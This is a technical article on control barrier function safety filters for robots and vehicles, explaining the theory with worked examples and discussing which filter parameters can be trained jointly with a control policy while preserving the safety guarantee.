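# Learning control barrier function parameters end to end together with the policy

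## The safety filter and the numbers in it that can be learned

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for keeping a machine out of states it must not enter. Given a rule such as "the robot must not hit the wall", it yields a limit on the action the machine may take at each moment. Engineers usually apply that limit through a safety filter, a small optimisation problem solved between the controller and the machine. The filter passes commands within the limit unchanged and replaces any other command with the closest one that respects it. The controller can be almost anything, including a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument rests on the filter and a model of the machine. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists uses that include cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors and a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones.

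The rule defines what counts as unsafe, while numbers in the filter determine how early it acts, how abruptly, and through which of the machine's actuators. Designers have mostly picked these numbers by hand. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have instead trained them by gradient descent together with the policy, the function (now usually a neural network) that maps the machine's state to an action. Here, "end to end" means that training adjusts both using one loss, a score for how well the task went.

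### From a rule about states to a limit on actions

The theory starts from a model of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), u is the action, f describes how the state drifts when the action is zero, and g describes how the action enters. Such a model is control-affine: f and g can be as nonlinear as one likes, but doubling u doubles its effect. Most vehicles and robot arms fit this form, and it keeps the filter cheap to solve.

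A function h of the state encodes the safety rule. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside, so the safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0. Safety means that this set is forward invariant, meaning that a state that starts in the set stays in it. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, if the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

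Nagumo's test says nothing about what to do before the edge, which makes it awkward as a recipe for control. One early remedy demanded dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. That is safe and nearly useless, since a robot three metres from a wall could then never come closer than three metres. The modern condition, which Ames and colleagues present, lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

Here κ is a class-K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and equals zero at zero. Far from the edge κ(h) is large and h may drop quickly. At the edge κ(h) is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state that matters, at least one available action satisfies the inequality. Writing ∇h for the gradient of h and substituting the model gives

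∇hᵀf(x) + ∇hᵀg(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x))

Once the sensors have measured x, u is the only unknown in this line, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the action. Ames and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on h and on the smoothness of the controller, any controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the state in the safe set. If κ also takes negative values for negative h, the inequality pulls the state back after a gust or a modelling error pushes it outside.

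### The filter and its closed form

Let k(x) be the action that the nominal policy proposes. The filter returns the u that minimises

½ (u − k)ᵀ G (u − k)

subject to the barrier inequality. G is the cost matrix, which must be positive definite; with G equal to the identity, "closest" has its everyday meaning. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones fast enough to do it again at every control step.

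With a single barrier constraint and no limits on the actuators, no solver is necessary. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, write the answer explicitly. Define

η = ∇hᵀ(f + g k) + κ(h)

which is the room to spare that the proposed action leaves in the inequality. Then

u = k, if η ≥ 0

u = k − η G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀg G⁻¹gᵀ∇h), if η < 0

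When η is nonnegative, the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. When η is negative, it adds a correction just large enough to bring η up to zero. The correction points along G⁻¹gᵀ∇h, and the denominator is the amount by which adding this vector to the action would increase ḣ, the rate of change of h.

### A robot and a wall

Take a robot that drives straight at a wall, with h its distance from the wall in metres and its speed u as the action. Then dh/dt = −u. Choose the simplest class-K function, κ(h) = αh, where the constant α is the gain. The barrier condition becomes

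u ≤ αh

Suppose the policy always commands 1 m/s. The formula above gives η = αh − 1, so the filter does nothing while h is larger than 1/α and then sets the speed to αh. With α = 1 it starts to act 1 m from the wall, and with α = 5 at 0.2 m. In the model, neither robot hits the wall, because the permitted speed shrinks to zero with the distance. Starting from 1 m away, the robot with α = 5 comes within a centimetre of the wall after 1.4 seconds, while the robot with α = 1 takes 4.6 seconds.

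This kind of loss is called conservatism. It is how much earlier, or more strongly, the filter intervenes than safety in the model requires. In the wall model the robot can change its speed instantly, so safety requires no intervention until the moment of contact. Every finite gain is therefore conservative to some degree, and a larger gain always looks better. But a real robot can only brake so hard, and the model leaves this out. When the filter begins to act, the robot must slow down at α metres per second squared, which is gentle for α = 1 but about half the acceleration of gravity for α = 5, which may be more than a real robot can manage.

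The barrier method itself is only partly to blame for the lost time. Ames and colleagues show that for a bounded safe set, if any controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition for *some* class-K function. Conservatism enters when a designer commits to one particular function, because for a fixed κ the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect in a simulated robot steering around a round obstacle. With fixed filter parameters, the barrier constraint became active too early, and the robot swung wider than the path it had learned to imitate.

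### When the action is acceleration

The driver or controller of a car chooses its acceleration rather than its speed, and acceleration affects the distance to the wall only through the speed. As a result, u does not appear in the first derivative of h, and the barrier inequality does not limit the controller's choice. The relative degree of the constraint is the number of times h must be differentiated before u appears. It is one for the robot above and two for the car.

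Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, deal with this by chaining barrier conditions. For a car that approaches a standing wall at speed v, the first condition is the old one, now read as a statement about the state:

ψ = αₑh − v ≥ 0, with αₑ the first gain

This limits speed by distance. The second condition treats ψ as a barrier function in its own right and demands dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. Acceleration a does appear there, and rearranging gives

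a ≤ αₑα₂h − (αₑ + α₂)v

The first condition limits speed, and the second limits acceleration so that the first always holds. A car cruising at 1 m/s must start braking 2 m from the wall if both gains are 1, or 0.4 m from it if both are 5. These distances are twice those for the robot whose action was its speed, because the car cannot change speed instantly and must start braking before the speed limit drops to its current speed.

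In a high-order barrier, unlike a first-order one, changing a gain changes which starting states the safety guarantee covers, as well as how the car drives. The proof holds only for starting states where both h and ψ are non-negative, and ψ contains a gain. A car that starts half a metre from the wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s, is outside this certified set when αₑ = 1 and inside it when αₑ = 5.

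Xiao and Belta simulated a 1,650 kg car that starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a car travelling at 13.89 m/s, with a required gap of 10 m and braking limited to 0.4 g. They compared three shapes of class-K function: a square root (in the second link of the chain, with a linear first link), linear and quadratic. With a gain of 1, the square-root version restricted the car's acceleration from the start, when it had 90 m to spare, and the car never reached its desired speed. Doubling the gain fixed this. The quadratic version needed a gain as low as 0.02 to keep the required braking within the limit. After 20 seconds it still held the car about 13 m further back than required, while the other two had brought it to within a fraction of a millimetre of the required gap. Because the gains differed between the shapes, the experiment doesn't show which shape is best, but it does show that one cannot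 choose shape and gain separately.

The wall example shows why. With a gain of 1, the quadratic, linear and square-root functions all allow 1 m/s at one metre from the wall. At two metres they allow 4, 2 and 1.4 m/s, and at half a metre they allow 0.25, 0.5 and 0.71 m/s. A higher power therefore allows more speed beyond one metre and less within it.

### The numbers that can be learned

| Quantity | What it does |
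|---|---|
| Gain | Sets how fast h may fall at a given value of h, and so where the filter starts to act |
| Shape of the class-K function | Divides the caution between far from the edge and close to it |
| Margin | Subtracts a reserve inside the barrier constraint, to cover model errors and disturbances |
| Cost matrix | Decides which components of the action the filter changes, once it has to change something |
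| Slack weight | Sets the price of violating a constraint that the designer has made soft |

The gains have different names in different papers. Xiao and Belta call them penalties, which is confusing at first because a larger penalty loosens the constraint far from the edge. Others call them decay rates or response parameters.

Margins are needed because the model is never exact. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the safe set, rather than the original, stays invariant when disturbances act on the system. In the wall example, the size of the relaxation depends on α. If the wheels run 0.1 m/s faster than the filter commands, the robot with α = 1 settles where h = −0.1, which means it hits the wall. With α = 5 it settles where h = −0.02, so a higher gain shrinks this particular error. Adding a margin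 of 0.1 m/s, which changes the condition to u ≤ αh − 0.1, removes the error for either gain.

The cost matrix has no effect in the wall example, because the action has only one component and the matrix cancels out of the formula. It matters once the robot can move in two directions. Suppose the robot reaches a wall at 45 degrees to its path, and the policy proposes 1 m/s straight ahead. With equal weights, the filter returns 0.5 m/s ahead and 0.5 m/s to the side, so the robot slides along the wall. If changes to the forward component are weighted four times as heavily as changes to the sideways one, the filter returns 0.8 m/s in each direction. The robot slides faster, but its speed towards the wall is zero in both cases. In a filter with one constraint, the cost matrix G never affects whether the filter acts, because η does not contain G.

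The term "slack weight" covers two different things. In the quadratic program of Ames and colleagues, the slack relaxes only the constraint that steers the system towards its goal, and the barrier constraint stays hard. A designer can also soften the barrier constraint, so that the program has a solution even when the constraint and the actuator limits conflict. Suppose the wall filter minimizes ½(u − 1)² + ½ps², where u is the speed, 1 m/s is the policy's proposal and s is the amount by which u exceeds the barrier's limit. At the wall, the filter then allows a speed of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.1 m/s when p is 9. If the policy proposes 10 m/s, the filter with the same p allows 1 m/s at the wall. A soft barrier therefore discourages collisions without excluding them, and the speed it allows depends on what the policy proposes.

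### Why people want to learn them

Hand tuning is slow because the gains influence behaviour only through the solution of the quadratic program, so a small adjustment can change the result unexpectedly, as Zhang and Tron (2026) explain in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*. In their system, a person flies a robot by remote control and feels a force on the hand controller that reflects the difference between their command and what a barrier filter would have chosen. The operator replays a recorded flight and marks what the force should have been in a few places. An optimiser then adjusts the gains to match, with separate gains for separate groups of obstacles. One operator might want early, strong warnings near pedestrians and weak ones near a static obstacle, a preference that no safety rule contains. The robot always executes the human's command,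 so the work is relevant to finding good gains but not to whether learned gains keep a robot safe.

Even a well-tuned gain is a compromise if it stays fixed across all situations. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) describes the problems with gains that are too cautious or too aggressive. A cautious gain activates the constraint early and usually keeps the filter feasible, but it makes motion slow or roundabout. An aggressive gain allows better progress until the system nears an obstacle without enough braking or steering authority left, and then no action satisfies both the constraint and the actuator limits. Because the right gain in open space may be wrong in a corridor, there is interest in methods such as BarrierNet, where a network recomputes the gains from what it observes.

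A policy trained without its safety filter learns to control a system that will respond differently once the filter is added. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained such a policy to fly a small quadrotor along a reference path. With the filter added only after training, the drone tracked the path poorly. This mismatch often causes chattering, in which the controller keeps pushing against the constraint, the filter keeps stopping it, and the machine jitters. Including the filter in training gave smoother flight and better final performance, and removed constraint violations during training. Their filter predicts a short way ahead and is not a barrier filter. They argue that the training changes carry over to any filter, which is plausible, though these experiments did not test it.

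When a policy trains behind the filter, there is no single rule for whether to learn from the action it proposed or the one the machine executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, on the executed action, since otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, must store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. Both sources warn that a policy can come to depend on its filter. Whether that matters depends on the plan for deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead combines a closed-form barrier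 filter with an extra reward term during training, so that a humanoid robot can then walk around obstacles and climb stairs without the filter.

Even if training the policy behind the filter works well, the filter's own numbers need training too, because the policy cannot make up for a filter that forbids safe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter prevents every violation and is otherwise as permissive as possible, a policy trained in the filtered environment converges to the best safe policy, so separating the filter from the policy loses no performance in the long run. A barrier filter with a fixed gain is not as permissive as possible. With α = 1, the filter at the wall forbids 1 m/s at half a metre, which is safe under the model. Unless the filter changes, a policy trained behind it can at best become the best policy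 for α = 1, which still takes 4.6 seconds to get within a centimetre of the wall.

A badly matched filter can also keep a system from reaching its goal, not just slow it down. Chen and colleagues start from nominal controllers that reliably reach the goal, and cite earlier results showing that adding a barrier filter can undo this. The filtered system may circle forever, run off without bound, or come to rest in the wrong place, such as in front of an obstacle between it and the goal. They tune the nominal controller, the gain and the cost matrix together, by gradient steps on simulated trajectories. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, which cover only linear systems with linear controllers, this removed stable resting points away from the goal. Their general formulation also allows h to vary, but they hold it fixed in the method they run.

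## What the safety proof requires and what training may change

Chen and colleagues were right to hold h fixed while tuning the other parameters, as the safety theorem shows. Gradient descent changes every trainable parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a task loss usually contains no term for invariance. To keep the guarantee through training, a designer has to know which parameters the proof depends on, and how.

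### The theorem and its proof

Take a machine whose state x(t) evolves under the filter's output, and let h be continuously differentiable. Suppose that

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

at every moment, both inside the safe set and in some region around it. Suppose also that κ(0) = 0 and that κ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any given point it changes at most L times as fast as its argument, for some finite L. Then a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 for as long as the motion lasts.

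To prove this, assume that h does become negative. Since h changes continuously, there is a moment t₁ at which h = 0 and just after which h is negative. Close to zero, κ(h) is at most L|h| in size, and |h| = −h when h is negative. So just after t₁

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) ≥ −L|h| = Lh

Moving Lh to the left and multiplying by e^(−Lt) gives

d/dt (e^(−Lt) h) ≥ 0

The quantity e^(−Lt) h is zero at t₁ and cannot decrease afterwards, so h cannot be negative just after t₁, which contradicts the assumption.

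This comparison argument bounds h from below by the solution of dw/dt = −κ(w), which stays at zero if it starts there. For κ(h) = αh, the bound is h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). The robot that took 4.6 seconds to come within a centimetre of the wall followed this bound exactly.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* proves the same theorem in one line from Nagumo's test, which requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. In *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain that the proof needs a locally Lipschitz closed loop if the filter enforces the inequality only inside the safe set. If the filter enforces it on a larger region, the proof does not need that assumption, and the safe set also attracts states from outside. The larger region seems better for a trained controller, since it is hard to check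 how smooth a network has become.

The theorem also requires that the set h ≥ 0 contain only states that the safety rule permits, and that the machine start inside this set. The filter must compute dh/dt from a correct model, always have at least one available action that satisfies the inequality, and enforce the inequality without exceptions.

### Why the gain is free

Let a network compute a multiplier γ(x) from the state, so that the condition becomes

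∇hᵀf(x) + ∇hᵀg(x)u ≥ −γ(x)κ(h)

On the boundary h = 0, we have κ(h) = 0, so the right-hand side of the constraint is zero for any γ. A gradient step of any size on γ therefore does not change the constraint there.

The comparison argument also holds after this change. If |γ| stays below some number M during the motion, then −γκ(h) ≥ −ML|h| for h near zero, whatever the sign of γ, and the rest of the argument is the same with ML in place of L.

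*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a design condition for a controller trained jointly with its barrier parameters. It replaces κ(h) with a learned function α(x, h). The theorem requires that α(x, 0) = 0 for every x, that α is locally Lipschitz in h, and that every state has at least one action satisfying both the barrier constraint and the actuator limits. The paper meets the first requirement by multiplying an ordinary class-K function by the output of a network. This output is unconstrained, so it can be negative.

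Their controller can also jump between actions as the state changes, which breaks the usual assumption of a smooth closed loop. They therefore use Filippov solutions, a standard way to define motion under a discontinuous controller, in which the velocity at a jump may be any mixture of the velocities on either side. Because the barrier constraint is linear in the action, a mixture of permitted actions is also permitted, so h still satisfies the inequality at almost every moment.

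The condition on α comes from *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019), which examines how weak the requirement on κ can be. It calls a continuous function μ minimal if the lowest solution of dw/dt = −μ(w) starting from w = 0 never drops below zero. There can be several such solutions when μ is not Lipschitz. The paper proves that any minimal function can replace κ. No wider class works, because if μ is not minimal, the system dw/dt = −μ(w) with h = w satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere and still leaves the safe set. Most designers will need only the corollary that every locally Lipschitz μ with μ(0) ≤ 0 is minimal. Such a function need not increase, and it may be negative where a class-K function would be positive.

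One of their examples is dx/dt = x with h = x. A state with positive x moves away from zero, so the set x ≥ 0 is invariant. But h falls when x is negative, which no extended class-K function allows. The function μ(w) = −w allows this, and it corresponds to a gain of −1.

Zhao and colleagues cite the corollary directly, which leaves a small gap because the corollary covers functions of h alone and their α also depends on the state. The appendix by Konda and colleagues on time-varying functions fits better, because α(x(t), h) is a function of time and h along any one trajectory. It is enough that the comparison equation has unique solutions and that the function is never positive at h = 0. A continuous network multiplied by a fixed Lipschitz κ meets these conditions, because the network's output stays bounded over any finite stretch of a trajectory.

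The safety guarantee can fail if the multiplier γ grows without bound near the boundary. Suppose the wall robot's multiplier is γ = 1/h for h > 0, and 0 at h = 0. If γ is held at its value in any one state, γh is linear in h and zero at h = 0, so the condition appears to hold. Along the robot's path, though, γh is 1 everywhere except at h = 0. The filter therefore permits 1 m/s at every positive distance, and a robot that crosses the boundary at that speed spends no time at the one point where the filter would stop it. A continuous network cannot produce this multiplier exactly, but it can come close, for example by following 1/h down to h = 1 mm. The theorem then holds, but the robot has to stop from 1 m/s within about that millimetre.

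The safety proof allows a negative multiplier, but it is usually a bad idea. With γ = −2 and κ(h) = h, a robot one metre from the wall must retreat at 2 m/s or more, and if its top speed is 1 m/s, no available action satisfies the constraint. Outside the safe set, the constraint becomes too weak. At h = −0.01, it lets h keep falling at up to 0.02 m/s, so the filter no longer brings the robot back after a disturbance. Xiao and colleagues avoid both problems in BarrierNet by defining the multipliers to be positive, and the proof still holds.

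### Letting the filter choose its own gain

Since the gain is free, the filter can pick it afresh at every step. The optimal-decay filter does this by making the gain a second unknown in the quadratic program. It minimises

½ (u − k)ᵀ G (u − k) + ½ p (ω − ω₀)²

subject to

∇hᵀ(f + gu) ≥ −ω κ(h), ω ≥ ω₀

Here ω₀ is the gain the designer would like, and the weight p is the price of exceeding it. Practitioners used this form for some years before anyone had worked out its properties in detail. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, supply a closed form. Let η₀ be the room to spare that the proposed action leaves when the gain is ω₀. If η₀ is negative, the filter returns

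u = k − η₀ G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀg G⁻¹gᵀ∇h + κ(h)²/p)

This filter differs from the ordinary one only in the term κ(h)²/p in the denominator. Far from the boundary this term is large, so the filter corrects the action less and raises the gain instead. At the boundary the term is zero, and the two filters give the same action.

In the wall robot example, with a proposed speed of 1 m/s, κ(h) = h and ω₀ = 1, the ordinary filter allows 0.5 m/s half a metre from the wall. The optimal-decay filter allows 0.6 m/s there when p = 1 and 0.98 m/s when p = 0.01. At the wall, the allowed speed is zero for every positive p, so training may change p as freely as the gain.

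The extra freedom helps most where no fixed gain works. Ong and colleagues consider a cart at position q between walls at −1 and 1, controlled by its acceleration, and use h = 1 − q². With gains of 2 in both links of the high-order chain, the first condition is ψ = dh/dt + 2h ≥ 0. At the midpoint, ψ = 2 and dψ/dt = −2v² regardless of the acceleration. The second condition, dψ/dt ≥ −2ωψ, therefore becomes v² ≤ 2ω. With ω fixed at 1, a cart that crosses the midpoint faster than 1.41 m/s has no permitted action. Larger fixed gains only raise the speed at which this happens. In their simulation, the ordinary filter's commands grew without bound near the midpoint, while the optimal-decay filter, which varied only the gain in the last link, stayed well behaved.

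The optimal-decay form also extends the theory to unbounded safe sets. The older converse result, which finds a suitable κ for any safe system, assumes that the safe set is bounded. Ong and colleagues prove that if the closed loop is locally Lipschitz and ∇h does not vanish on the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when some nonnegative function θ(x) satisfies dh/dt ≥ −θ(x)κ(h) throughout it. To show that the inequality implies invariance, the proof sets h = 0 and recovers Nagumo's condition. For the converse, it starts from Nagumo's condition and defines θ as the rate at which h falls, divided by κ(h), wherever h is positive and falling, and as zero elsewhere.

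In 2026 Cohen and colleagues extended the equivalence to safe sets with many constraints, even infinitely many. Infinitely many constraints arise in filters that predict the motion under a backup controller, since each future instant adds one. The main extra assumption is that at every boundary point some direction increases all the active constraints at once. Cohen and colleagues also show that a single decay variable is enough for all the constraints if, at every boundary point, some action makes all the active ones increase.

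In principle, a state-dependent gain lets a policy express every safe behaviour that these theorems cover, but the gain may have to be very large. To permit 1 m/s towards the wall at a distance of one centimetre, ω must be 100, and at one millimetre it must be 1,000. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that, for rules that require a matrix to remain positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalues), the scalar decay rate needed to certify a given action can also grow without limit near the boundary.

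This can happen even to an action that looks harmless. Suppose the matrix H has diagonal entries 0.0001 and 1, and the action changes only the off-diagonal entries, at a rate of 1. To first order, the small eigenvalue does not change. Yet the condition dH/dt + ωH ≥ 0, which requires the left side to have no negative eigenvalues, holds only if ω is at least 100. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* replaces the single decay variable with a matrix of p² variables for a p-by-p constraint. Capping the gain that a trained network outputs never endangers invariance, but it rules out some safe actions close to the boundary.

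### Training h itself

Training can change the gain freely only if h stays fixed. Suppose h = d + b, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and b is trainable. With a loss that rewards speed, gradient descent increases b, because a larger b lets the robot go faster at every distance. With b = 0.2, the filter still keeps h ≥ 0, but it brings the robot to rest 20 cm beyond the wall's surface. The theorem still holds, but for the set d ≥ −0.2, which includes positions inside the wall.

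The set h ≥ 0 must exclude collisions, and the available actions must also be able to keep the system inside it. Consider a car that can brake at 4 m/s², with h = d − cv², where d is the distance to a wall and v is the speed. The term cv² reserves a stopping distance, and full braking keeps h from falling only if c is at least 1/8. Suppose training lowers c to 0.1. The set h ≥ 0 still contains no collisions, since h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. But at 10 m/s its boundary lies 10 m from the wall, and the car needs 12.5 m to stop. No available action satisfies the barrier condition there, so with c = 0.1, h is not a control barrier function for this car.

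Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, builds neural safety functions that rule out one of these two failures. The network learns only a nonnegative correction, which the method subtracts from a directly computed constraint such as the signed distance to the obstacles. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has represented, however inaccurate the network is. The car's cv² is a correction of the same form, and if it is too small, the set can still contain states from which the car can't stop. Derajić calls the learned functions barrier candidates, which is accurate because the construction doesn't guarantee that they are valid barriers. He trains them offline, without a task loss, on solutions from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a collision is avoidable.

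Training can also make the robot unsafe by changing the gradient of h, even if the zero level stays in place. Konda and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that applies directly to the wall. Suppose training changes h = d to h = d³, paired with κ(h) = 3h^(2/3), which is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The barrier condition at distance d is −3d²u ≥ −3d², which simplifies to u ≤ 1 away from the wall. At the wall, both sides are zero, so the constraint permits any speed. A robot that drives toward the wall at 1 m/s satisfies the condition throughout the safe set and still hits the wall.

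The safety guarantee fails in this example because both the gradient of h vanishes on the boundary and κ has infinite slope there. Fixing either problem restores the guarantee if the filter also enforces the condition just outside the safe set.

An infinite slope at h = 0 can be acceptable. With h = d and κ(h) = √h, a robot that starts one metre away reaches the wall in two seconds at a constant deceleration of 0.5 m/s², which is gentler than with any large linear gain. The Lipschitz proof no longer applies, but the safe set stays invariant if the filter extends κ to negative values outside it, because h must then rise whenever it is negative. A trainable exponent below one is therefore safe only with that extension.

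### Offsets, margins and the model

A general-purpose network that takes x and h as inputs has bias terms, so its output at h = 0 is almost never zero. If it learns κ(h) = αh + c with c positive, the wall robot comes to rest at h = −c/α, and no finite gain α removes this overshoot. This can be fixed by multiplying the network's output by a class-K function of h, as Zhao and colleagues do, or by subtracting the network's value at h = 0.

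An offset of the opposite sign is a margin, and the corollary of Konda and colleagues allows it because it requires only μ(0) ≤ 0. Training may therefore adjust a margin as long as it cannot become negative. The architecture has to guarantee this, for example with an output function that returns only positive numbers, because a penalty in the loss would still let training accept a negative margin in exchange for a lower loss elsewhere.

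Errors in the dynamics model act like offsets. For example, the wheels that ran 0.1 m/s too fast had the same effect as c = 0.1. Joint training can introduce such an error if gradients from the task loss update the parameters of f. Training can then lower the loss by making f predict a drift away from the wall, because the filter allows a higher speed when it expects that drift. The model should therefore be trained only on prediction error.

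Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, separate what the safety proof requires from what training may change. They fit their model to recorded transitions by regression and set a margin from its errors on held-out data. In BarrierNet, Xiao and colleagues take the dynamics as given, so they have no dynamics model to learn. They also exclude the actuator bounds from the trainable parameters, which is sensible because learning wider bounds would not increase the motor's torque.

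Feasibility limits the choice of gain. Ong and colleagues note that any class-K function is compatible with h when the actuators have no limits and the action always affects the derivative in the barrier condition. With limited actuators, the choice of function can determine whether h is a valid barrier function. Zhao and colleagues assume that an allowed action exists in every state, but a gradient step on the gain can break that assumption.

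### Slack

A soft barrier constraint replaces the inequality with dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) − s, where the filter's objective penalizes the slack s. On the boundary, where h = 0, this becomes dh/dt ≥ −s, and s need not be zero, so h can still decrease. The decay variable ω instead multiplies κ(h), which is zero on the boundary, so the constraint there remains dh/dt ≥ 0. Both variables make an infeasible quadratic program feasible in many states, but only the decay variable preserves the safety proof.

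With the quadratic price ½ps² from the wall example, a proposed speed k and a gain α, the robot comes to rest at

h = −k/(pα)

For k = 1 and α = 1, the overshoot is 11 cm when p = 9 and 1 mm when p = 1,000. No finite weight p makes it zero. A millimetre may be tolerable, and a designer who caps the policy's output can bound the overshoot. Without a cap, the policy could learn to propose 100 m/s, which would raise the overshoot at p = 1,000 to 10 cm.

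With a linear penalty ρs, the filter instead returns the larger of k − ρ and zero at the wall, so the constraint is effectively hard whenever ρ is at least k. This too depends on a limit on what the policy proposes, and in states where no action satisfies the hard constraint, the slack is positive however large ρ is.

Kushwaha and Biron include slack in their filter and state that it diagnoses infeasibility but does not certify safety, which is a sensible way to use it. Their method had no constraint violations on two cart-pole tasks. On simulated locomotion tasks the slack was often active, from which they concluded that their simple speed barriers did not suit those machines. If the slack is exactly zero throughout a run, the hard constraint held during that run, but it may not hold in the next.

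Xiao and colleagues describe BarrierNet's constraints as softened without loss of the safety guarantee. They use "softened" to mean that a positive, trainable multiplier scales each class-K function, as γ does above. Their barrier constraints have no slack, so the actions must satisfy them in full.

### Starting states and removing the filter

For a first-order barrier, the certified set is the safe set itself, h ≥ 0. This set doesn't depend on the gain, so once h is frozen, training can't move a starting state out of it. For a high-order barrier, the certified set also depends on the earlier gains, so a gradient step on one of them can remove the guarantee from a state that had it before. The guarantee applies only to machines that start in the set, although a positive gain makes the filter steer a machine outside it back where an allowed action exists.

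Finally, the proof requires the inequality to hold in every state of the closed loop after training. The filter enforces this while it runs. When a designer removes the filter, as *CBF-RL* does with its humanoid, the inequality holds only where the policy has learned to satisfy it. Good test results are then evidence about the policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

Zhao and colleagues remove the quadratic program and run no optimiser at deployment, but the final layer of their network projects each proposed action onto the permitted set, so every output still satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron keep the filter and execute only the filtered action, but they add a penalty that trains the policy to propose actions the filter would accept, so the policy relies on the filter less over training.

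### What to freeze

| Component | May be trained freely | May be trained within limits | Must be frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | Any continuous network | | |
| Gain of a first-order barrier | For invariance, any value that varies continuously with the state | Positive, so that the filter steers back from outside; feasible under the actuator limits | |
| Weight p on the decay variable | Any positive value | | |
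| Shape of the class-K function | | Zero at h = 0, with finite slope there | |
| Margin | | Never negative at h = 0, and small enough to leave an allowed action | |
| Cost matrix | | Positive definite | |
| Earlier gains in a high-order barrier | | The certified set moves with them | |
| Barrier function h | | On its own training data, with a new verification afterwards | While the task loss is training the rest |
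| Model (f and g) | | On prediction error, with a new margin afterwards | While the task loss is training the rest |
| Actuator limits | | | Always, at their true values |
| Hardness of the barrier constraint | | | No slack, whatever its weight |
| Presence of the filter or projection layer | | | In place at deployment |

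## Making gains, margins and weights trainable

Gradient descent can move a parameter to any real value, but most of the filter's parameters must stay within a valid range. A gain should be positive, a margin must not fall below its reserve, and a cost matrix must be positive definite. The simplest remedy is to train an unrestricted variable r and compute the filter's parameter from it with a fixed function whose outputs are always valid. Projecting the parameter back onto its valid range after each update also works, but it adds a step.

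### Gains and class-K functions

For a gain that must stay positive, the usual function is the softplus:

α = α_min + log(1 + eʳ)

The softplus log(1 + eʳ) is positive for every r. It is close to r when r is large and close to eʳ when r is very negative. The floor α_min matters because the softplus and its slope are both about 0.00005 at r = −10, so further training barely changes a gain that low. With no floor, a hand-tuned starting gain of 1 corresponds to r = log(e − 1), or about 0.54.

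A gain that also needs an upper limit can use a sigmoid:

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

The upper limit on α depends on what the machine can physically do. In the wall example, the filter makes the robot brake at α times its speed, so if the policy never proposes more than 1 m/s and the robot can brake at up to 3 m/s², α_max is 3. The slope of the sigmoid vanishes at both ends, so a gain that reaches a limit tends to stay there. If a trained gain ends up at α_max, its value reflects the designer's limit rather than the data.

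Learning the whole class-K function takes a network that is increasing in h and zero at h = 0. One hidden layer is enough for most purposes:

κ(h) = εh + Σᵢ aᵢ [tanh(wᵢh + bᵢ) − tanh(bᵢ)]

Softplus functions keep the aᵢ and wᵢ positive, while the bᵢ are unrestricted. Each bracket increases with h and equals zero at h = 0, so the sum does too. The slope of the sum never exceeds ε + Σ aᵢwᵢ, which gives the finite bound that the safety proof requires. The term εh keeps κ growing far from the boundary, where the tanh terms flatten out. A deeper network works the same way if all its weights are positive, its activation functions are increasing, and the designer subtracts its output at h = 0.

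With a single unit and a negligible ε, κ(h) = tanh(2h) is such a function. It behaves like a gain of 2 near the wall and never permits more than 1 m/s at any distance, a combination that no single linear gain provides.

*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) describes an earlier method by Chriat and Sun (2023), which models a general class-K function as a neural network and trains it jointly with a reinforcement-learning policy, while a quadratic program enforces the barrier condition. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues object that the quadratic program optimises only one step ahead, so it can become infeasible during training before the policy has learned to avoid states where this happens.

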